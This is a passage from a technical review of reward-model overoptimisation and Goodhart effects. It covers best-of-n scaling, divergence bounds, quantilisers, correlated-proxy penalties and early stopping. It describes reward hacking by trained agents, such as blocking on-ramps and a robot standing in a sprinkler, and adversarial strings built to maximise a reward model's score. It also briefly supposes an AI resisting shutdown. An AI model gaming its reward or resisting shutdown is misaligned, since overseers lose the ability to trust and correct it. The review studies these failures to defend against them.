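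One test question asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a small proxy was "A sponge". Among 30 it was an object for stirring liquid, and among 100 it was a tornado. Each scored higher than the last on the proxy and lower on the gold model. But among 30,000 it was a pothole, which scored even higher than the sponge on the gold model. The smooth curves therefore appear only after averaging over many questions.

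Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with them gold reward would always rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that heavy optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The other candidate is heavy-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, though a different test, on random strings of tokens, was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, so the fall more likely happens because the errors depend on the kind of answer.

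The experiment's gold model is itself only a proxy for people, so the curves cannot show any damage caused by differences between the two.

### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve in methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a rise and fall when the reward comes from a written checklist. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. These results come from training, which can teach a model to write answers it would almost never have produced before.

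Reviewers disagree about whether selecting harder with best-of-n must eventually make answers worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues shows that, for a broad class of methods, quality inevitably improves at first and then declines. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reads the same analysis as allowing four patterns, including steady improvement. The second reading must be right about imperfect proxies in general, because a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount still ranks the answers perfectly.

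In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao's design with newer and larger models. They asked how the amount of training data affects the peak, a relationship for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions.

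In a simplified model with normally distributed gold rewards, they prove that the gain over the original model is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The two terms in the minimum come from separate limits. First, a small move away from the original model can bring only a small gain, however good the proxy is. Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so we can't use the data to identify anything better than the best of those. The proof of the second limit follows the same steps as the proof of the earlier bound for a parent choosing among n schools. Once K exceeds the logarithm, selecting harder no longer raises the bound, though the formula doesn't show whether the reward levels off or falls.

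The measured peaks grew roughly linearly with √(ln M), as predicted. With noise-free labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation, far more than a line in M or √M. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fit about equally well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Using 500 times as much data raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

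Gui and colleagues judged selections by whether the answers were correct, instead of using a gold model. They had a model with 7 billion parameters write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions, and four reward models picked among them. When the reward models were given both question and answer, the share of correct picks showed no statistically supported fall for any of the eight pairings of reward model and question set. In one case where the reward model was given only the answers, the share peaked when it picked from 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it picked from 256. They also examined public data with 32 answers per prompt across five kinds of task, where failures among the top-scoring answers were rare and all occurred in code generation.

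This is evidence against treating the strong form as the default, at least for moderate selection on tasks with checkable answers. It can't show what happens at larger n. In simulations with Student's t errors, true utility began to fall by n = 512 when the tails were fattest. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually come back down.

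A defect that affects only a proxy's highest scores stays hidden until best-of-n selection uses an n large enough to reach them. If two proxies differ only in the top share δ of their scores, the expected true utility of their selections differs by at most nδ times the range of true utility. A fault in the top millionth can therefore lower expected true utility by at most 0.1% of the range at n = 1,000, but it can decide nearly every choice at n = 10 million. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite set of options can show that selection keeps helping when n exceeds the size of the set. This supports Maier and colleagues' argument that nobody can locate in advance the point where selection stops helping.

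## What can be guaranteed if the optimiser stays close to known behaviour?

Nobody can tell in advance where harder selection stops helping, so a designer may prefer to limit how far the optimiser departs from behaviour whose results she knows. If she also knows how the unmeasured part of true utility varies under that behaviour, she can bound how far that part will fall, even without knowing how it relates to the proxy.

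Let x be a complete behaviour, such as a school's full timetable or a language model's whole answer. Write p₀(x) for its probability under the reference distribution and p₁(x) for its probability after optimisation, with E₀ and E₁ for the corresponding averages. If true utility is m + w, then

gain in true utility = (E₁[m] − E₀[m]) + (E₁[w] − E₀[w]).

The designer can measure the first bracket, so she needs a limit on how negative the second can be.

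The limits below apply to control as well as selection, provided that a given behaviour x leads to the same w on average whether it arose in the ordinary way or the optimiser chose it. This is the stability condition again, applied to the whole behaviour instead of the score. It is much easier to meet because the behaviour includes the methods, such as a school's timetable and teaching, which can differ between schools with the same score. It can still fail if other people react to the optimiser, for example if good teachers leave once they learn that an algorithm sets the timetable.

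### Two measures of departure

The *KL divergence*, which the previous section used to measure the amount of optimisation, is

KL = Σ p₁(x) · ln( p₁(x) / p₀(x) ).

For each behaviour, we take the logarithm of how many times more common it has become, then average over the new behaviour. The *chi-squared divergence* leaves out the logarithm:

χ² = Σ (p₁(x) − p₀(x))² / p₀(x) = E₁[ p₁(x) / p₀(x) ] − 1.

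The KL and χ² divergences are both zero if the optimiser's behaviour matches the reference distribution, and infinite if it does something that never happens under that distribution. If the optimiser picks at random from the top tenth of ordinary behaviours, each of these becomes ten times as common, so KL is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and χ² is 9.

**If w is sub-Gaussian.** Let D = E₀[w] − w be the amount by which w falls below its reference average, and suppose D is sub-Gaussian with scale σ. We can rewrite an average under p₀ as an average under p₁ by weighting each behaviour by p₀/p₁. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, for any t > 0

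ln E₀[e^(tD)] ≥ t·E₁[D] − KL.

The left side is at most t²σ²/2, so E₁[D] ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2. Choosing the best t gives

fall in average w ≤ σ√(2 KL).

This is the earlier bound for a parent choosing among n schools, with KL in place of ln n.

**If we know only the variance.** Let s be the standard deviation of w under the reference distribution. The change in its average is

Σ (p₁ − p₀)(w − E₀[w]) = Σ [ (p₁ − p₀)/√p₀ ] · [ √p₀ · (w − E₀[w]) ].

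By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here these are χ² and s², so

fall in average w ≤ s√χ².

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that, for best-of-n selection, KL is at most the value given by the previous section's formula, and χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

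| Best of | KL | Largest fall if w is sub-Gaussian | χ² | Largest fall if only the variance is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.1σ | 1.3 | 1.1s |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.9σ | 7.3 | 2.7s |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.5σ | 31 | 5.6s |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.4σ | 499 | 22s |

Best of 64 is a realistic amount of selection. OpenAI used it with WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, and got better results than with the version trained by reinforcement learning.

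The first limit is nearly tight. If w is normal and always falls as m rises, the option with the highest m out of 64 has a w about 2.34σ below average, and the limit is 2.52σ. The second limit allows for a much stranger case, in which w is slightly above average for nearly every option but drops sharply among the very highest scorers, reaching 11σ below average at the top. A sub-Gaussian tail rules out this case, but knowing the variance alone does not.

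Both formulas for best-of-n can overstate the departure when there are few possible answers. In constructed examples, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows the actual KL levelling off while the usual formula keeps rising, because best-of-n is already selecting the best available answer and more samples change nothing. The limits still hold in such cases but are looser than necessary.

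### Quantilisers

A third bound suits cases where the unmeasured part can only subtract from the proxy. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent called a *quantiliser*, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed. The agent ranks the behaviours in a reference distribution by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. The reference distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action.

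No behaviour becomes more than 1/q times as common as before. So for any cost c(x) that is never negative,

E₁[c] = Σ p₁(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (p₀(x)/q)·c(x) = E₀[c] / q.

Choosing from the top 10% can multiply the average harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, only that it is small on average under ordinary behaviour.

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected proxy value with the same protection. If a rule gave some behaviour more than p₀/q probability, all the harm might come from that behaviour, and the average harm would then rise by more than a factor of 1/q. Within that limit, the best rule gives the highest-scoring behaviours p₀/q each until the probability runs out, which is what a quantiliser does. Best-of-64 selection makes no behaviour more than 64 times as likely, so it has the same guarantee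 as a quantiliser with q = 1/64. If the proxy is normally distributed, best-of-64 raises its average by 2.34 standard deviations, while the quantiliser raises it by 2.51.

Suppose the proxy is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ordinary behaviour has an average hidden cost of 0.01.

| Fraction q | Average proxy value | Largest average cost | Guaranteed true utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
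| 50% | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is highest, at 1.94, when q is about 2.6%. Below that, each tenfold cut in q adds less than one unit to the proxy and multiplies the possible loss by ten.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when the unmeasured part can also be a benefit. Suppose w is +1 for nine ordinary behaviours in ten and −9 for the tenth, so that it averages zero. If the bad tenth happens to score highest on the proxy, a quantiliser with q = 10% lowers average w from 0 to −9. Ordinary behaviour looked harmless only because benefits cancelled the costs, and the quantiliser kept the costs. In general, if w is at most c and averages zero in the reference distribution, it can fall to −c(1 − q)/q. If w has no upper limit,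 the quantiliser has no guarantee at all, and only imitating the reference behaviour is safe. (Knowing the variance restores a guarantee. In the example w has a standard deviation of 3 and χ² is 9, so the chi-squared bound gives the same fall of 9.)

Carey also tested quantilisers in three games with flawed scores. A car had to reach a finish line, but its proxy measured how far right it was, so it could score well by staying on the hill. A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning, so it fell over. A pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilisers learned from between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per game. They beat full optimisation of the proxy in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in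 the other two, including pinball, the only game that met the theorem's condition. These quantilisers were neural networks trained on a limited sample to approximate the exact quantiliser that the theorem describes.

Repeated choices weaken the protection. An agent that picks from the top half of its options ten times in a row can make a particular sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the known behaviour. If the harm adds up from step to step, the expected harm can at most double. But if the harm depends on the combination, as when ten small cuts together close a school's music department, it can become up to 1,024 times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the known weaknesses of ordinary quantilisers.

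### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that people trust a proxy because it correlates with true utility in ordinary behaviour. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with true utility under a reference policy is r, where r > 0. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true utility than the reference policy, which is how this report defines harm.

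To see what a correlation guarantees, measure both quantities in standard deviations from their reference averages, with Z for true utility and M for the proxy. We can then write

Z = rM + e,

where the remainder e averages zero, is uncorrelated with M and has variance 1 − r². Optimisation raises the average of M by some gain G. The chi-squared bound limits how far it can lower the average of e, so

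gain in true utility ≥ rG − √((1 − r²)χ²).

Laidlaw and colleagues split the proxy instead of true utility, writing M = rZ + e′. The same steps then lead to their published theorem,

gain in true utility ≥ (1/r) · ( G − √((1 − r²)χ²) ),

which is the stronger of the two whenever it promises a gain. The table applies both to best-of-n selection with r = 0.8 and a normally distributed proxy. The last column gives the actual gain if the proxy and true utility are jointly normal.

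| Best of | Proxy gain | Simple bound | Published bound | Gain if jointly normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −0.20 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −1.48 | −1.26 | 1.88 |

The proxy gain grows slowly with n, but √χ² grows roughly as √(n/2), so the guarantee soon disappears. Both bounds are also somewhat looser than necessary, because part of the departure from the reference distribution raised the proxy, and that part can't affect e, which is uncorrelated with the proxy. Replacing χ² with χ² − G² in the simple bound corrects for this and raises the guarantee to 0.54 for the best of 4. For the best of 64 it is still −1.17, and a guaranteed gain there would require a correlation above about 0.91.

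A negative bound means that optimisation could do harm despite a correlation of 0.8, not that it will. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which no policy makes the bound positive, even though some policy improves on the reference in both proxy and true utility.

An estimate of r from a sample can be much too high. Suppose one behaviour in a million inflates the proxy by 1,000 standard deviations without being any better. This doubles the proxy's variance and lowers r from 0.8 to about 0.57, but a random sample of 10,000 behaviours would miss it 99% of the time.

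### What to stay close to

In RLHF, developers usually reduce the reward by a penalty based on the KL divergence between the model's choices and those of the original model, the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend using the chi-squared divergence instead, which penalises behaviour much more heavily when it is rare under the reference policy. They also recommend comparing the policies' *occupancy measures*, or how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, rather than only the choices each policy makes once in a situation.

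Their insulin example shows why the second change matters. A controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step makes almost the same choices as the reference controller, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in the glucose levels reached would then be large, even though a penalty on differences in choices would be very small. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

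They tested the penalties in five settings where optimising the proxy alone does harm. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and true utility depends on total commuting time. Self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving while everyone on the ramps waited. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the insulin proxy gives more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. For the chatbot, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for true utility. In the gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes can instead stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it.

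| Setting (true reward, higher is better) | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
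| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

These are medians of five runs, each with the penalty strength that worked best for true reward. A designer who can't measure true utility can't choose the strength that way. She could set it in proportion to √(1 − r²), based on the theorem, or raise it until the bound is positive, but both require an estimate of r. The program also had to estimate the occupancy divergence with a second neural network, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the trained policies. The results are still encouraging because the occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy in every setting, while the usual penalty did not for insulin.

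*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* follows up on Laidlaw and colleagues' work by training a policy against the worst reward function consistent with an assumed correlation with the proxy. It reports better worst-case returns than their method.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

The bound σ√(2 KL) requires the proxy's error to have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that without them, a small KL divergence does not limit the average error. For any reference distribution with a heavy tail and a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

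Suppose the proxy normally overstates true utility by more than t with probability 1/t³. An optimiser can raise the average proxy value by at least about 10 by behaving normally almost all the time and producing an error above t with probability 10/t.

| Size of error | Frequency after optimisation | Frequency before | KL | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10⁹ | 0.15 | 100,000 |
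| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| Above 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

The errors get larger as they get less frequent, so the proxy gain stays the same while KL shrinks towards zero. KL can shrink because it counts only the logarithm of how much more common a behaviour has become. If the errors were normal, raising their average by 10 standard deviations would take a KL of at least 50 nats. The chi-squared divergence grows down the table, so a chi-squared penalty prevents this kind of proxy gain as long as the error has a finite variance.

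If true utility has a light tail, its average hardly changes when the KL divergence is tiny, so these policies neither gain nor lose much. The developer sees a high reward and a small divergence, but her model is no better than the one she started with. A KL penalty can therefore protect against harm here and still fail to make a rising proxy a sign of real improvement, which is what developers want from it.

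Whether training would find such a policy is less certain. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which could allow true utility to grow too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. Under a cap, a model can diverge by improving its ordinary answers or by producing extreme errors more often. Once the errors are large enough, producing them more often raises the proxy more, so optimisation favours them over quality. Their result for light-tailed, independent errors carries over from selection to a KL penalty if true utility also has a light tail. Loosening the penalty then raises true utility without limit.

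Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail but can create a new error. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in random samples, but such samples rarely reach the extremes. They therefore also searched for strings of tokens that Starling 7B-alpha, one of their two reward models, would score as highly as possible. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, and the chat model had a probability of about e^−1340 of writing it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward, so the string doesn't provide the large gain in reward for a small KL shown in the table. However, the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and its result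 is only weak evidence about the much larger reward models developers have built since.

### What the guarantees cost

The same inequalities that limit the fall in w also limit the rise in true utility, as in Aouad and colleagues' bound. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't raise this limit, because it depends only on the tail of the reward under the reference policy. A quantiliser that imitates people needs a q of about one in a million to reliably choose a plan that one person in a million would think of, and the possible loss then also rises by a factor of a million.

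In the traffic and insulin experiments, the chi-squared occupancy penalty allowed about 85% of the improvement from training on true reward. In the pandemic experiment, it allowed only 11%, because the best policies were far from the reference.

The reference behaviour must also be acceptable. Cross and colleagues describe a controller that sets two switches at a railway junction. The best setting sends both trains straight on, and the worst makes them crash. Their flawed proxy gives the correct value for three of the four settings but ranks the crash first. They use results of this kind to argue for designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, because even a strict accuracy test can accept a proxy that ranks a catastrophic outcome first.

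Suppose we give this proxy to a quantiliser with q = 10%. If the reference distribution picks among the four settings at random, the crash alone fills the top tenth, so the quantiliser chooses it every time. Suppose instead that the reference is a team of experienced signallers who usually send both trains straight and cause a crash once in 10,000 decisions. The quantiliser then causes a crash once in 1,000 decisions and otherwise sends both trains straight.

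Even a crash rate of one in 1,000 may be far too high for a railway. To guarantee a lower rate, the designer would need to know that crashes are rarer still under the signallers, and rare disasters are hard to rule out from records. If 1,000 recorded decisions contain no crash, she can be 95% confident only that the signallers' crash rate is below about 0.3%, and the quantiliser could raise a rate of 0.3% to 3%.

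## Can the proxy be repaired, or the optimisation stopped in time?

Staying close to known behaviour limits both the damage a proxy can do and the improvement it can bring. Designers who want more improvement can change the proxy, stop optimising it before it does harm, or spend resources measuring what it leaves out. After their theorems about loss, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose several remedies. For these, they keep the compactness assumption and also assume that true utility is concave and cost is convex, so marginal returns never increase and marginal cost never falls.

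### Holding the omitted attributes constant

Omitted attributes fall to their minimum levels because the robot can reduce them to increase the measured ones. If the robot can't change the omitted attributes w, they stay at their starting level w₀. Let the proxy be u(m, w₀), the true utility with w fixed at w₀. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility (Proposition 2).

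For the two schools with 20 units of teaching time, the rule works well:

| Starting point (m, w) | True utility at the start | After maximising m | After maximising m with w held constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.00 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.58 |

The best achievable value is 6.64. The rule prevents harm but leaves a shortfall, which is larger for the first school because it should have raised w as well.

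The robot has to leave alone many attributes that nobody has listed, so researchers have tried to limit a system's effect on the world as a whole. Armstrong and Levinstein, for example, proposed in 2017 to penalise an AI system according to how far the likely state of the world differs from what it would have been without the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly. A penalty on all change also discourages the changes people want, so someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.

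A ministry could instead hold the inputs constant, for example by forbidding schools to cut the hours for untested subjects. This protects w only if the same hours keep producing the same w, but a head teacher can move the best teachers to the tested subjects without changing the timetable.

### Revising the proxy

Designers usually revisit an objective after writing it. In an extended version of the model, the human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

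This alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the robot slightly raises a measured attribute and destroys a huge amount of an unmeasured one before the human next looks. The best guarantee is a gain of zero, which comes from switching the robot off at once (Proposition 3).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an unmeasured attribute only as far as a gain in the proxy requires. Under this assumption they prove a positive result. The result uses an attribute's sensitivity, which is roughly the true utility gained by spending one more unit of budget on that attribute.

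**Theorem 3.** Suppose the proxy covers the J attributes with the strictly highest sensitivities at the starting state, and values them as true utility does when the other attributes stay at their starting levels. Then, within some neighbourhood of the starting state, any state that an efficient robot can reach and that has a higher proxy value than the starting state also has a higher true utility.

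The proof works because, near the start, the robot moves each unit of budget from an attribute where it adds little to one where it adds more. Proposition 4 extends this to repeated revisions, provided that the robot moves slowly enough to stay inside the neighbourhood until the human next checks. The robot must also not interfere with the human's ability to change the proxy.

In the ranking system with squared costs, revenue and quality have the highest sensitivities at the start, so the designers initially chose the right proxy. Suppose the proxy rises by one unit a month. True utility rises from 16 to 20 over the first six months, when all four sensitivities become equal and the guarantee ends. If nobody intervenes, the entire gain is lost by month ten.

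Revision can also get stuck below the optimum. Suppose revenue, quality and diversity all stand at 4 and well-being at 7.2, which uses the whole budget and gives a true utility of 19.2. A proxy that can cover only two attributes has to omit one of the three attributes at 4. The robot may then take resources from the omitted attribute instead of from well-being, and true utility falls.

Combining revision with the first remedy solves this problem. In each round, the proxy covers only the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot holds everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility then converges to the best achievable (Proposition 5). If the robot finishes optimising in each round, the ranking system gets there in four:

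| Round | Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue, diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| 2 | Quality, well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| 3 | Revenue, quality | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

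The proof does not cover the case where the least sensitive attribute is already at its floor. The robot can then take nothing from it, and the procedure may stall even though a trade between two other attributes would help. Choosing the least sensitive attribute that is still above its floor avoids this.

### Does this measure the unmeasurable?

Neth objects that these remedies assume away the problem. The proxy needs different attributes in different states, so designers must be able to measure all of those attributes. They must also know the sensitivities, which depend on true utility, and hold constant things they may be unable to observe. Neth questions why designers who could do all this would use a proxy at all.

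The table supports his claim. The proxy includes well-being in rounds 2 and 4, although the designers originally left it out because it was extremely hard to measure. The school that starts at (2, 2) has the same problem. Once it has used its spare time to raise m to 4, an extra unit of time spent on w adds four times as much true utility as one spent on m, so the ministry should now reward w, which it can't measure.

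I think the objection is decisive for attributes that nobody can measure at all, but weaker for those that are just expensive to measure. Theorem 3 requires the designers to know which attributes are most neglected, and a panel of school inspectors may know that curiosity is one of them without being able to quantify it. Revision also requires this information only at intervals, so a recommender company could survey its users twice a year even if it can't survey them after every click.

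Machine-learning researchers sometimes use several proxies at once and require a system to do well on all of them. Neth accepts that this can help, but it doesn't account for an attribute that every proxy omits. He also considers specifying no proxy and requiring only that the system's preferences be consistent. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few such rules acts as if it maximised some utility function. That function need not be a good one, so a perfectly consistent AI system could still kill everyone.

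### Would a complete list of attributes be enough?

Even if the designers list and measure everything that matters, they can still misjudge how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Cross and colleagues call a proxy that rises with every relevant attribute, but may trade them off at the wrong rates, a *tradeoff proxy*. As noted earlier, such a proxy can have its maximum at any point on the Pareto frontier.

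The full theorem, which assumes a bounded feasible set and continuous functions, also covers the converse. For any level v below the best achievable, if some point on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of v or less, there is a tradeoff proxy whose optimisation is certain to leave expected true utility at or below v in the limit; otherwise no such proxy exists. The frontier here includes points that feasible states can only approach. The proof constructs a proxy with a contour that touches the feasible set only at such a point. Accurate data do not prevent this, since the agent that runs the restaurant in the paper's example measures both meals and satisfaction correctly.

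A complete list guarantees that the optimiser ends on the frontier. It could end at the worst feasible state only if the frontier contains a point for which no other feasible point is worse in every respect. Cross and colleagues draw a feasible set with such a point but call it "not terribly natural".

The theorem does not specify how wrong the exchange rates have to be. In the quarter disc, where true utility is m + w, a proxy that weights m twice as heavily as w loses 5% of the best achievable utility, and one that weights it ten times as heavily loses 23%. True utility falls to 1.5, a loss of 25%, when the error is about sixteen to one.

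A simple argument limits the loss on any feasible set. Suppose true utility is a weighted sum of attributes that can't be negative, and the proxy V overstates each weight by a factor between 1 and r. Then V always lies between u and r·u. If x is the state that maximises V and y is the best state,

u(x) ≥ V(x)/r ≥ V(y)/r ≥ u(y)/r.

So if no weight is off by more than a factor of two relative to the others, the optimiser keeps at least half of the best achievable utility. An omitted attribute has a weight of zero in the proxy, so no finite r bounds the error. A complete list of attributes with roughly correct weights is therefore much safer than an incomplete list, though a complete list with arbitrary weights guarantees little.

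Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing could catch a bad proxy. In a finite world where no state is perfect, they prove that a test rules out every catastrophic proxy only if it allows no errors. A railway with 20 two-way switches has about a million settings, so a proxy that is right about all but one of them may still rank a crash first. A test can allow some errors if people would be fully satisfied with more of the states. If a tenth of all states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to misjudge every one of them, so a test that allows errors in fewer than a tenth of states will reject it. (This version of the theorem requires true utility to take at least three values.) In a continuous world, where the best state has value 1 and the worst 0, no such test works, however strict. The proof starts with the true utility function and adds a spike at the worst state, narrow enough for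 the proxy to pass the test.

These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say they don't show that such proxies are likely. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Calculating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. An obvious candidate is a distribution that favours simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

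### Stopping when things get worse

Neth prefers a more modest remedy. The designers build the best proxy they can, optimise it, and stop as soon as true utility starts to fall. They then look for a better proxy and repeat. They need only notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. This rule doesn't guarantee that they reach the optimum, or even improve on the starting point, since true utility may fall from the first step, but it does prevent a long decline towards the floors.

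The fall in true utility may be hard to notice, because the effects of optimisation can take time to appear. In the ranking system, true utility peaks in month six. If the damage to diversity and well-being takes three months to show, the designers stop in month nine with a true utility of 18.6, well above the initial 16. If it takes four months, they stop in month ten, when true utility is back to its starting level.

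True utility may also fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as a natural disaster or someone else's interference, and the designers would then stop a programme that was helping. They could also let a harmful programme continue because general improvement hides the damage. Neth adds that laws or institutions may keep an organisation optimising a proxy that everyone can see is failing, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. He still thinks making AI systems accept shutdown is probably easier than building the ideal proxy for every state.

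### Stopping at a known angle

Karwowski and colleagues propose an early-stopping method that does not require measuring the true reward. They prove that it avoids the drop in true reward and that the reward it gives up is limited. The designer must supply an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

The reason follows from the geometry described earlier. If the program is moving at an angle ψ to the proxy's direction, it is moving at an angle of at most ψ + θ to the true reward's direction, and the true reward can't fall while that angle is no more than 90°. The program should therefore stop once

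ψ > 90° − θ.

If the program continued, at least one true reward within the limit would fall. On the path of steepest ascent, ψ never shrinks, so the program would not become safe again.

In the quarter disc, the correct angle is 45°. Suppose the optimiser starts on the edge at m = 0.25 and w = 1.39, where true utility is 1.64. The table shows where it stops for different limits.

| Assumed limit on the angle | m | w | True utility |
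| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75° | 0.37 | 1.37 | 1.73 |
| 60° | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.93 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 30° | 1.22 | 0.71 | 1.93 |
| 10° | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.64 |
| 0° (never stops early) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

With too high a limit, the optimiser misses some of the improvement it could have made, about three quarters of it at 75°. If the limit is too low, the fall returns, and at 10° it erases the entire gain.

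So the method requires the designer to know how much the proxy misses, rather than the true utility itself. If all attributes matter equally, the angle is 18° for a proxy that covers nine in ten of them and 60° for one that covers a quarter. A designer who has overlooked an attribute will underestimate the angle. A designer who knows nothing about the true reward has to assume an angle close to 90°, because two random directions are nearly at right angles when there are many dimensions. The program then has to stop almost as soon as it meets a constraint.

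Karwowski and colleagues also derived a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when designers are uncertain about the true reward. They found that the drop in true reward was smaller for agents that give most weight to immediate reward.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Both ways of stopping limit how far the optimiser goes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask whether a designer could avoid these limits by describing her goals in more detail. A *consequentialist* objective scores only outcomes. For example, a designer might reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it herself.

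In their model, the designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly what each policy would bring about and picks the one with the highest expected proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. The result depends on three quantities:

- τ is the safety threshold, the lowest expected true reward that does not count as a catastrophe. It is at most what the best policy chosen in complete ignorance would earn.
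- ε describes what happens when a capable agent optimises a reward unrelated to what people want. It is the average true reward in that case plus half its standard deviation.
- p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the chance that an agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over possible environments. The highest of these chances is p.

Suppose that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and that they carry no information about what the agent can bring about. Then an agent that reaches the threshold must have a proxy that carries at least

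(1/p) · [ τ log₂(τ/ε) + (1 − τ) log₂((1 − τ)/(1 − ε)) ]

bits of information about the true reward.

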